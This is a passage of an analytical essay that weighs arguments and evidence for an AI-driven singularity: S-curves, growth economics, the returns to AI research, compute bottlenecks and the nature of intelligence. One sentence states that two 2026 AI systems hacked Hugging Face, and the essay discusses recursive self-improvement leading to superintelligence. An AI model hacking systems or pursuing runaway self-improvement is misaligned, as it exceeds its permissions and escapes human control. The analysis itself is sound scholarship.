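In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis replies that a chain of S-curves itself follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off. When an S-curve reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% above it (0.13 ÷ 0.87), a gap that careful observers would notice. A trend that still looks exponential must therefore be below about 13%. He also thinks that a process cannot affect society seriously until it reaches 10% of its final size. He concludes that any trend that looks explosive today has only a factor of seven to ten left to grow.

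The 13% figure is mathematically sound, at least for this type of S-curve, but the conclusion depends on the 10% figure, which is an analogy with trees. Kurzweil calculates that computing has already improved by a factor of trillions and that physics allows trillions more. If he is right about the physical limits, computing changed society when it was at less than a trillionth of its ceiling, and Modis's lower bound fails. Modis could answer that demand will set a much lower ceiling than physics does. He expects computing power to fall at least 25 powers of ten short of Kurzweil's ultimate figure, mostly because people will not want so much of it, just as drivers stopped asking for faster cars. Curve-fitting cannot settle which of them is right about demand.

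His example of American oil shows the difficulty. Total production grew exponentially for most of a century, then diverged from that path after 1951 and began to look like an S-curve. But in 2018 annual output passed its 1970 peak, because drillers had learned to extract oil from shale. An S-curve fitted to past production can show the limit of the methods in use, but it can't show whether someone is about to find a better one.

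Kurzweil's main complaint is that most of Modis's examples are irrelevant. Car accidents, AIDS cases and economic output are not information technologies, so an S-curve in any of them does not contradict Kurzweil's law. This defence works, but a law that covers only information technology does not establish that progress as a whole accelerates. He needs a further reason to think that cheap computing will transform everything else, and the one he gives is that engineers will use it to copy the methods of the human brain and build intelligent machines.

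Vinge, who also replied to Modis, says more directly that what matters is how much computation and software it takes to produce superhuman intelligence. Both men's arguments start from a trend but depend on AI.

### Who counts the milestones?

Modis did another test with data that Kurzweil had borrowed from him. In 2002 Modis collected 302 "milestones" in the history of the universe from fifteen timelines and grouped them into 28 clusters. They run from the Big Bang to 1995, the date he gave to both the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The clusters get closer and closer together towards the present, and Kurzweil used this pattern early in *The Singularity Is Near*.

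To turn the dates into a measure of change, Modis assumed that all 28 milestones were equally important. He defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. A milestone followed by a 50-year gap therefore counts as twice as much change as one followed by a 100-year gap. He fitted the results with both an exponential curve and the bell-shaped curve that describes the speed of growth along an S-curve. The two curves matched the past about equally well but gave very different dates for future milestones.

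| Milestone | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

The curve here is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years. Each gap between milestones is a little less than half the one before, so infinitely many milestones would have arrived by about 2023. Plotted against time, the curve is a hyperbola, like von Foerster's.

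Twenty years after the original study, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that the exponential would have produced milestones in 2008 (2009 in his tables), 2015 and 2018, but that none had appeared. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024, first published in 2022), he checked all five predicted dates up to 2021 and again found nothing comparable to the internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He concluded that the S-curve was right and that the next milestone would come around 2033, possibly as AI.

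In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) changed his count by treating the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone on a par with the internet. It came 28 years after the previous milestone. The exponential had predicted a gap of 14 years and the S-curve 38, so the S-curve was slightly closer, missing by 10 years instead of 14. The rest of the record favours the S-curve much more clearly, since infinitely many milestones have plainly not arrived.

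Modis has since refitted his curve to 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. He now places humanity close to the peak of complexity and expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052.

All of this depends on who decides what counts as a milestone. For the 2025 version, Modis used the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", a list from the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, a list he had drawn up with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 events from ChatGPT that he checked and edited. He emailed more than a hundred Nobel laureates. Besides Boyer, he credits two laureates and two other scientists, who each saw the list and suggested one or two additions. He himself decided that nothing qualified between 1995 and 2021 and that AI did in 2023.

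A believer could just as easily choose as milestones the smartphone (2007), CRISPR gene editing (2012) and the transformer (2017), the design behind today's language models. Those dates would make the exponential look plausible, at least until 2020. Modis's method cannot reject them, because it assumes that milestones are equally important instead of measuring whether they are.

Modis himself raised a deeper doubt after a woman told him that he should have included Facebook, which she considered as important as the internet. He wondered whether people in a thousand years would have heard of either. Recent events always stand out more than distant ones, so a list made in any century might show milestones crowding towards the present. He has since answered that the most important events do not fade, and that his fit depends mainly on the six most recent milestones, which cover too short a period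 for people to have forgotten anything major. But people may also include recent events that later generations would leave out, and they are most likely to do this for the last few centuries.

Even if one accepts the list, the test is weak evidence for or against Kurzweil's date of 2045. Modis acknowledged in 2012 that his estimate of when the exponential reaches infinity, the early 2020s, could easily be wrong by more than twenty years, which is enough to include 2045.

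### What economic history adds

World economic output is a better measure because estimating it doesn't require choosing milestones. Three economists have used it to look for a singularity, and they disagree partly because they expect a singularity to take different shapes.

Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) found that estimates of world output over two million years fit a series of exponentials well, each corresponding to a way of life. In round figures from his 2008 essay in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Farming sped up growth by a factor of nearly 300, and industry by a factor of 60. A third jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

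In the 2000 paper, Hanson thought such a jump might come within a century, because each earlier era had ended after the economy grew by a factor of a few hundred. He called the evidence weak, and it is, since the pattern rests on two transitions. Von Foerster's hyperbola requires the growth rate to keep rising, so decades of steady growth count against it. Hanson expects steady growth within an era and a sudden change at the end, and the last fifty years are consistent with that. But growth would also look steady if no further jump were coming.

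David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) returned to the smooth hyperbola and added random shocks. In his model, wars, plagues and lucky inventions push the economy off its path and later growth starts from the new level, whereas a simple curve treats every departure from the trend as an error in the data. He fitted the model to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In the best fit, the growth rate rises by a little under half each time the economy doubles, and the median date for infinite output is 2047.

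Roodman, who does not believe in infinite output, takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its recent history suggests. When he added natural resources that the economy can use up, some simulated futures ended in collapse instead of explosion. He also found that growth in recent decades had been slower than the model predicted.

The slowdown matters more than the date. Nobody recorded world output in 5000 BC, so economists estimate it mostly by multiplying the population by a subsistence income. Most of Roodman's curve is therefore von Foerster's population curve in different units. It reflects a period when more output meant more people, and it began to fail when that stopped being true. The 2047 date depends on the old feedback still operating, and birth rates indicate that it does not.

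In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate best known for his work on climate change, asked what signs an economy would show if information technology were about to make its growth explode. He then looked for those signs in American data.

One set of signs concerns what people buy. Suppose 10% of spending goes on products whose output grows at 20% a year and the rest on products whose output grows at 1%. The whole economy then grows at 2.9%. If the fast-growing products reach half of all spending, growth rises to 10.5%. But rapid progress also makes products cheaper, and if people do not buy enough extra to make up for the lower price, the fast-growing products shrink as a share of spending. At a 5% share, the economy would grow at just under 2%. Computers can therefore improve at any speed without causing an economic singularity if people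 spend most of their money on things that computers barely improve, such as housing and care.

The other signs concern production. If computers and software can replace workers easily, firms will use more of them as their prices fall. A growing share of income will then go to the owners of capital, and growth will speed up because firms can build machines to do work that would otherwise need more people. If machines can only assist workers, the shortage of workers will hold growth back however cheap the machines become.

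Most of Nordhaus's tests came out negative. Productivity growth was not accelerating. Capital's share of income was rising, as a singularity would require, and so was the share of information technology within capital, but both were rising so slowly that he put a singularity about a century away or more. His data end before the AI boom of the 2020s, so they cannot settle what AI will do. They show that half a century of the rapid progress in computing that Kurzweil's law describes did not make the economy accelerate.

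### From a trend to a condition

Nordhaus's question about replacing workers bears on the loop that used to accelerate growth, in which extra output supported more people, and more people had more ideas. That loop broke, and industrial machines did not restore it, because factories could use their profits to buy more looms, but more looms did not produce more ideas. Alexander points out that AI might restore the loop, because spending money on AI could directly create more researchers.

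Suppose that a fixed number of human researchers improve technology enough for the economy to grow at a steady 2% a year, so that output doubles every 35 years. Now suppose that machines can do all of the research, and that society always spends the same share of its output on them. When the economy has doubled, it can afford twice as many machine researchers, and growth rises to 4%. The next doubling takes about 17 years and the one after that about 9. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to roughly 70 years, so growth is hyperbolic again.

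The new loop could also run much faster than the old one, because raising and educating a human researcher takes more than twenty years, while copying a program takes only another computer to run it on. In principle, anything that turned output into researchers would create a similar loop. A return to large families in rich countries would do so, but only at the speed of human generations.

The example depends on two assumptions that the historical record cannot confirm. One is that machines can do every part of research. If some essential part still needs people, the number of people will limit the whole process, as in Nordhaus's case where machines only assist. The other is that ideas do not become harder to find. If every doubling of the economy makes the next improvement twice as hard, twice as many researchers will achieve only the same 2%, and growth will never accelerate.

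## Would AI that improves AI set off an explosion?

An intelligence explosion could happen even if ideas become harder to find, as long as AI adds research effort faster than the difficulty rises. I. J. Good ignored this condition in the 1960s when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. Later writers have tried to specify what each step from one machine to the next requires, and a few have begun to measure those requirements.

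### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the believers' case premise by premise. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that person exceeds a mouse. His premises are:

1. AI will exist before long.
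2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

If all three are true, superintelligence will arrive. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument could be sound even if Kurzweil's dates are much too early. In 2010 Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at more than one half, but said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

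Each premise also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a ban on research could do this. AI+ systems might also decide that creating successors was against their own interests. Chalmers kept the definition narrow because a broader one would reduce the argument to the trivial claim that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. He thought that if a singularity didn't happen, the most likely reason would be that people or machines chose not to go ahead.

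He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and such a simulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. He grants that evolution may have needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. Because he measures intelligence by behaviour alone, he doesn't need to show that the machine would be conscious.

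Whether the second premise holds depends on how people create AI. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can get geniuses by doing it better. Improving a brain simulation also stops helping once the copy is accurate. Machine learning is different, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. Today's leading AI systems come from machine learning, so the premise looks fairly safe unless intelligence has a natural limit close to the human level, which Chalmers sees little reason to expect.

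The third premise is a more exact version of Good's idea. Suppose that the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its human designers, and that this makes it a 10% better designer. It can then create a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, which can do the same. After 49 generations, the latest machine is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original human designers.

The argument for an intelligence explosion only works if greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the argument's most crucial assumption. If each generation's gain were only half the one before, progress would level off. The thesis only has to hold for one type of machine, over enough generations to reach superintelligence.

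Chalmers offers only slight evidence for the proportionality thesis. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or nothing important. David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that this is a single example from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both objections seem right, though they don't show that the thesis is false.

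An explosion could also be too narrow to matter, in which case few people would call it a singularity. Chalmers grants that machines might become vastly better at programming without becoming much better at science, diplomacy or anything else people care about. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar possibility, in which AI becomes very good at improving AI while its usefulness in the wider economy grows slowly.

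Proportionality also doesn't determine how fast this would happen. If every generation is 10% more intelligent and takes a year to build, the result is ordinary exponential growth. Chalmers expects later generations to arrive faster because they will run on faster hardware. Whether better software alone would speed them up depends on how much research each improvement takes.

### When does growth speed up?

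Economists often describe the production of ideas with a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Let A be the level of AI software, measured by how much work a given set of chips can do with it, and let R be the amount of research effort. The growth rate of A is proportional to

R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.5, progress becomes only about 1.4 times as fast. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each time the software doubles, the same researchers achieve half the percentage growth they did before.

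As long as people do the research, growth slows unless companies keep hiring. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on those chips, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio, called the *returns to research*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 1.2, doubling all the research ever done makes the software about 2.3 times as efficient. The same chips can then run 2.3 times as many AI researchers, so the next doubling of research comes sooner. If r is 0.7, the software becomes only 1.6 times as efficient, and the next doubling takes longer.

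The effect on doubling times is easy to work out when λ is 1:

- **r = 1.2.** Here β is 1/1.2, or about 0.83, so the growth rate is proportional to A^0.17. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.17, or about 1.12, and the next doubling takes about 0.89 times as long. The doubling times add up to 1 + 0.89 + 0.79 + …, which is about 9 times the first.
- **r = 0.7.** Here β is about 1.43, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.43). Each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the one before, and the total has no limit.

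If the first doubling takes a year, the software reaches each level after the following number of years.

| Software level | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 times | 4.0 | 5 | 9.9 |
| About 1,000 times | 6.3 | 10 | 53 |
| About 1 million times | 8.3 | 20 | About 1,100 |
| Infinite | 9.2 | Never | Never |

If r were 1.2, an explosion would be hard to recognise at first. After four years, the software would be only one year ahead of steady exponential growth, and researchers could easily mistake the difference for noise. In the last eleven months, the improvement would go from a millionfold to infinite, according to the formula.

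This version assumes that better software translates directly into more research. Cunningham and colleagues break that assumption into steps. If algorithms 1% more efficient make AI 0.8% more capable, and AI 1% more capable speeds up the discovery of better algorithms by 0.5%, the feedback is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. They then add the direct effect of existing algorithms on the search for new ones, which is 1 − β, or about 0.17 when β is 0.83. Growth accelerates only if the total exceeds 1, and here it is about 0.57. A weak effect at one step can therefore prevent an explosion even after AI has taken over all the research, so they reject Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

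### Ideas get harder to find

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but he doubts that they would then improve fast enough, for long enough, to leave humans far behind.

Thorstad's first specific objection is that research gets harder as it proceeds, because the easy discoveries are made first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry increased its research effort enormously to offset an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem rather than from whoever is working on it.

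Believers can accept all of this, because β already accounts for it. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that standard growth models assume strong diminishing returns, yet still predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most useful work and the economy can turn its output into more AI workers. Ideas getting harder to find would prevent an explosion only if β is at least as large as λ.

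Thorstad's own example of computer chips suggests that it was much smaller in that industry. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times from 1971 to 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or just over 4 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of the transistor count, which puts r at roughly 5. There was no explosion in chips, because extra transistors did not become extra chip designers and because making chips took factories and money as well as ideas.

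The same history does undermine Bostrom's argument for an explosion. Bostrom assumed that computer systems had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant design effort. This would mean that β is zero, so an AI designing its own successors would double its growth rate each time it doubled its capacity. Thorstad points out that design effort was far from constant. Bostrom's derivation therefore fails, but an explosion requires only that β be less than λ.

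Drug research looks far less promising than chips, so r differs between fields. Finding r for AI software requires evidence from AI software itself.

### Bottlenecks

Thorstad's next objection is that the slowest essential part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If a machine instantly does nine hours of a ten-hour job, the job still takes an hour, so it is only ten times as fast. Improving hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that all of these could suddenly become thousands of times more efficient.

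One commenter under Harris's summary replied that intelligent researchers find ways round bottlenecks, and asked why bottlenecks had not kept machines from surpassing humans at chess and Go. Games are a poor comparison, because a program can easily play millions of practice games against itself but cannot build a chip factory that way. Another commenter argued more convincingly that progress in chips and algorithms comes from many small, largely independent improvements, and that developers can often replace a scarce input. If they run short of data, they can generate more with extra computing power or design algorithms that need less.

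A bottleneck can also shrink as fewer tasks need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats AI research as a large set of tasks, some of which only people can do. For any given share of human-only tasks, total research has a ceiling, even with unlimited AI labour. If no task can make up for another and a tenth of the work needs people, research can reach at most ten times what those people could do alone, which is the ceiling in Thorstad's example. Tadepalli's main calculation assumes that extra work on one task can partly make up for a lack of work on another, which raises the ceiling to about 370 times. If the human-only share falls to a hundredth, the ceiling rises to more than 100,000 times.

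In this model, AI never takes over the last human task, but an explosion is still possible if the human share shrinks fast enough and AI becomes more efficient fast enough. If AI learned to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips would supply the same amount of AI labour, spread over more work. Thorstad is therefore right that one fixed bottleneck would prevent an explosion, but he would need a further argument to show that some bottleneck will stay fixed.

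### Physical limits

Thorstad also argues that physical laws and limited resources constrain growth. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom. Packing more together makes chips overheat, and new factories cost billions of dollars. He expects any other route to better AI to meet similar obstacles eventually.

Better software on existing chips avoids these problems, but it must have limits too, and Thorstad suspects that some algorithms may already be close to the best possible. Recent progress makes this less likely for AI as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has since fallen by a factor of 700. Software was therefore far from its limit in 2019, but this doesn't show how much room for improvement remains in 2026. Chalmers argues more generally that evolution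 is unlikely to have stopped, by coincidence, close to the greatest intelligence that physics allows.

A limit matters only if software reaches it before much has changed. If r is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, software that could improve only 32-fold would reach its limit while doublings still took more than seven months, and the period might be remembered as a few good years for the industry. Software that could improve a thousandfold would be doubling about every four months by the end. People who agree on r can therefore still disagree about whether a singularity would follow.

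### Does intelligence keep up with its inputs?

The last of Thorstad's specific objections is that intelligence grows more slowly than the things engineers improve. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues that covered chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each case, computing power had grown exponentially while performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew 33 million times larger between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but hardly anyone would say that computers' intelligence grew by the same factor.

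The force of this depends on the scale. A chess rating is itself close to a logarithmic measure, since each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten. Steady gains in rating therefore mean exponential gains in the odds of winning. Chalmers acknowledges the same problem on his own side, because an argument that works on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. (He also restates his case in terms of particular abilities, for readers who doubt that intelligence is a single quantity.)

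The growth formula depends on how much research the AI gets done, not on a scale of intelligence, but Thorstad's objection still applies in a different form. The worked cases assumed that doubling software efficiency doubles research effort. If research effort rose only with the square root of efficiency, an r of 1.2 would act like an r of 0.6, and progress would slow. Anyone who measures how fast AI is becoming more efficient also has to show that the more efficient AI does proportionately more research.

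### Who has to prove what?

Thorstad thinks a singularity is very improbable before the evidence is considered, so its supporters need "correspondingly extraordinary evidence". He does not claim to have shown that it is impossible. Chalmers divides the burden of proof more evenly. He thinks opponents should say which step fails and why, and supporters should show that no obstacle will stop the process.

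Thorstad has the better case against anyone who claims that machines *will* become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people. That would require r to stay above 1 through many doublings, so showing that it is above 1 today would not be enough. Someone who expects AI research to speed up for a few years has much less to prove.

But Thorstad goes further and says that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". To support that, he would need evidence that r is well below 1 or that some bottleneck will hold. The general fact that ideas are getting harder to find does not provide that evidence, as the example of computer chips shows.

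A commenter on Harris's summary asked what evidence, short of the explosion itself, would convince Thorstad. A reasonable answer would be measurements showing that r exceeds 1 for AI software, together with evidence that AI labour can replace the other things AI research needs, above all computing power for experiments.

### The compute bottleneck

Researchers usually have to train trial models to find out whether an idea for improving AI works, and this takes chips. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for 100 trials a month. If it adds a million AI systems as researchers but no chips, it can still run only 100 trials a month. The new researchers can choose the trials more carefully and learn more from each, but at some point further thinking adds very little.

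How soon that happens depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a company raises its computing power per researcher by σ%. The table shows total research effort as AI labour grows and chips stay fixed, in an example where labour and chips start out equally important.

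| AI labour | Research effort if σ = 2 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 1.998 |

When σ is 0.5, an unlimited supply of AI researchers would not quite double the pace of research.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this changes the growth condition. If σ is above 1, an explosion still requires only that r exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share in research must exceed 1. With r at 1.2, a labour share of one half gives only 0.6, and an explosion would require a share above 83%. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can explode only if ideas become *easier* to find as software improves. In that case a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill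 and Wu consider fairly implausible.

They then tried to estimate σ from data on four AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they compared the relative price of labour and computing power with how much of each the company used. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per researcher. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means labour and computing power replace each other easily and the compute bottleneck is weak.

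Whitfill and Wu's second calculation counted trials at close to full scale instead of raw computing power. As the best models grow, a realistic trial also has to grow, so a company may need a thousand times more computing power to run the same number of useful trials. This calculation gave almost the opposite result to the first, with σ at −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers contribute nothing without extra trials.

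Whitfill and Wu do not say which calculation is right. The data are somewhat better for the first. But if the first were correct, the answer should have stayed the same when they took the size of the companies' models into account, and it changed completely. The second also has a serious weakness. Nobody publishes how much computing power each company uses for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of what the company used for training, a figure that comes from a single report about OpenAI in 2024. In effect, they assumed that the number of full-scale trials never changed, and then tried to estimate how companies adjust that number. Their staff figures also mix researchers with sales and product staff.

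Both results are also hard to apply to an explosion, because computing power per researcher rose in these data but would fall steeply in an explosion with a fixed number of chips. A company that uses extra chips well could still be unable to use a million extra researchers.

More efficient algorithms would not necessarily remove the bottleneck. They reduce the computing power each trial needs, but developers also use them to train better leading models, and trials then have to match the new standard. Running trials on smaller models would help more. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many trials on the same chips. Human researchers already do this to some extent, and AI would ease the bottleneck further if it became steadily better than people at predicting the results of large trials from small ones.

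Companies can also buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this in a wider loop, in which better AI raises output and some of that output pays for computing power and data. This loop could keep growth accelerating after progress from software alone had stalled, but its speed would depend on how quickly factories and power stations could be built. The compute bottleneck is therefore a stronger objection to an explosion within months than to one that takes decades.

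### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth of AI efficiency by the growth of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that the computing power needed for a given AI task has halved about 1.33 times a year, while research staff at leading AI companies has doubled about 1.24 times a year. The ratio is 1.07, just above the threshold, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli compares this figure with earlier estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and by Daniel Eth and Davidson.

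| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
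| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Progress in several fields, relative to research input | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, which favours believers more than Thorstad's general argument would suggest. But four of the six ranges extend below 1, where growth dies away instead of speeding up.

The biggest uncertainty is how fast AI efficiency is improving. Tadepalli combines four measurements. Three imply gains of roughly 2.5 to 3.2 times a year, based on the falling price of running language models, the computing power needed to train them, and progress in image recognition. The fourth, which is far lower, comes from researchers who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes that depend on scale. The remaining changes improved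 efficiency only 2.6-fold over eleven years. The highest of the four measurements would make r about 1.4, and the lowest would make it about 0.1.

The low figure, one of four, deserves particular attention because the question is what would happen if the number of chips stopped growing. If most past efficiency gains appeared only because companies kept training larger models, similar gains might not continue with a fixed number of chips.

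A second problem with these ratios is that they compare software progress only with research labour, while companies were also giving their researchers many more chips for experiments. If some of the progress came from those chips, the returns to labour alone are lower than the ratios imply. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental computing power, so an r of 1.07 in his results doesn't resolve the bottleneck objection. His price data also run only from April 2024 to November 2025, while his staff data go back to late 2022.

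Tadepalli also requires a second ratio, for the speed at which AI takes over tasks that only people could do, to exceed 1. He infers this ratio from the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. His main estimate of the ratio is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. He ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for his inputs, and both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the simulations only reflect the extent of disagreement in the published evidence. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest gains.

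The model omits the chips needed for experiments, and including them would make an explosion harder. It also omits AI that chooses research directions far better than any person, because Tadepalli counts such an ability only as greater efficiency at a task people already do. Including that ability could make an explosion easier.

The value of r can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculate that the feedback from AI to AI research is still too weak to sustain acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. They also point out that it could pass the threshold and later fall back below it, as the remaining ideas became harder to find or chips ran short. AI progress would then speed up for a while without more staff or chips, but slow down before reaching anything like superintelligence.

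## Does the nature of intelligence rule it out?

Every estimate of r is based on the assumption that machines can keep getting better at research. Some sceptics dispute that assumption rather than the numbers. They think believers have misunderstood what intelligence is, and that its nature rules out runaway growth even if chips, money and ideas are plentiful.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) set out six arguments against a runaway increase in machine intelligence in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. He expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years but doubted that they would then improve themselves exponentially. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had published almost the same objections a year earlier, although he leaned towards expecting a singularity. Yampolskiy (2017) then tried to answer both sets of objections in *The Singularity May Be Near*.

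### Faster is not cleverer

Computers run far faster than brains, and some believers conclude that machines will outthink people. Walsh, adapting an example from Vinge, replies that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. If speed does not add intelligence, faster chips alone cannot produce a superintelligence.

Yampolskiy replies that nobody has run the experiment. He suggests that a dog might learn to play a decent game if it had thousands of years of training, since some people live almost normally with most of their brain missing. He calls Walsh's argument speculation, but his own is just as speculative.

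A scientist is a better comparison than the dog, because an intelligence explosion starts from a machine that can already do AI research. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster while their computers stay the same, and guesses that progress might become 50 times faster. Limited computing power could make the true figure far smaller, but even a doubling would matter.

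Hutter explains why a mind's intelligence would increase less than its speed. A mind that runs faster than its surroundings has more time to think about each observation, but it gets no more observations. Its decisions improve, though probably only up to a limit set by the information it has. Walsh's argument is therefore a good answer to anyone who predicts a singularity from faster chips alone, but it has little force against a prediction that starts with a machine that is already a competent researcher.

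### Is there a level to pass?

Many believers expect progress to speed up sharply soon after machines reach human-level intelligence. Walsh sees no reason why that level should be special. He points out that Copernicus showed that the universe does not revolve around the Earth, and Darwin that people differ little from apes. It is also unclear whether a machine would have to surpass the average person or the most intelligent person who ever lived. Some believers answer that humans are special because they can build intelligent machines. Walsh thinks this assumes the conclusion, since nobody has shown that people are intelligent enough to build a machine that could start an intelligence explosion.

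Yampolskiy appeals to the Church-Turing thesis, a principle in the theory of computation. It implies that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a universal computer can, so the human level would be a real threshold. But being a universal computer is not enough for a machine to design its successor, because an ordinary laptop with enough memory is also a universal computer and does not do so.

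A simpler reply is that the threshold is the ability to do AI research, and the human level matters only because people do that research now. This is compatible with Walsh's view, since he accepts that *some* level of intelligence might be a tipping point. His complaint about circular reasoning still stands, because a machine could match today's researchers and still be unable to take the next step.

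Walsh assumes that cockroaches, mice and people all belong on one scale of intelligence. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, who study technology at the University of Sydney, rejected that assumption in 2026 in response to the executives' talk of a singularity. They argued that human and machine abilities differ too much to be placed on a single scale, so there is no point at which machines overtake people.

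*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* makes a related case against ranking minds from less to more intelligent. An AI system may excel at one task and fail at another that people find obvious. Such failures do not show that it lacks general intelligence, nor does a high IQ test score show that it has broad abilities. The systems of 2026 fit this description, since two of them hacked Hugging Face even though, by Marcus's count, they fail most of his ten feats.

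Riemer and Peter are right that nobody should expect AI to overtake humanity on a single day. But superintelligence does not require intelligence to fit on a single scale. A machine could pass the best mathematicians one year and the best biologists ten years later, and it would be superintelligent once it had passed the best people in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion might need only ability in AI research to start. Yudkowsky makes the practical point that people, unlike octopuses, have nuclear weapons, even if people are not smarter than octopuses in any absolute sense.

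A single scale is also possible. Hutter and his colleague Shane Legg defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They scored each agent from 0 to 1 on its average performance across all of them, with simpler environments counting for more. But the ranking depends on those weights, so someone who cared about different tasks could reasonably rank the same minds differently.

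### Getting better at getting better

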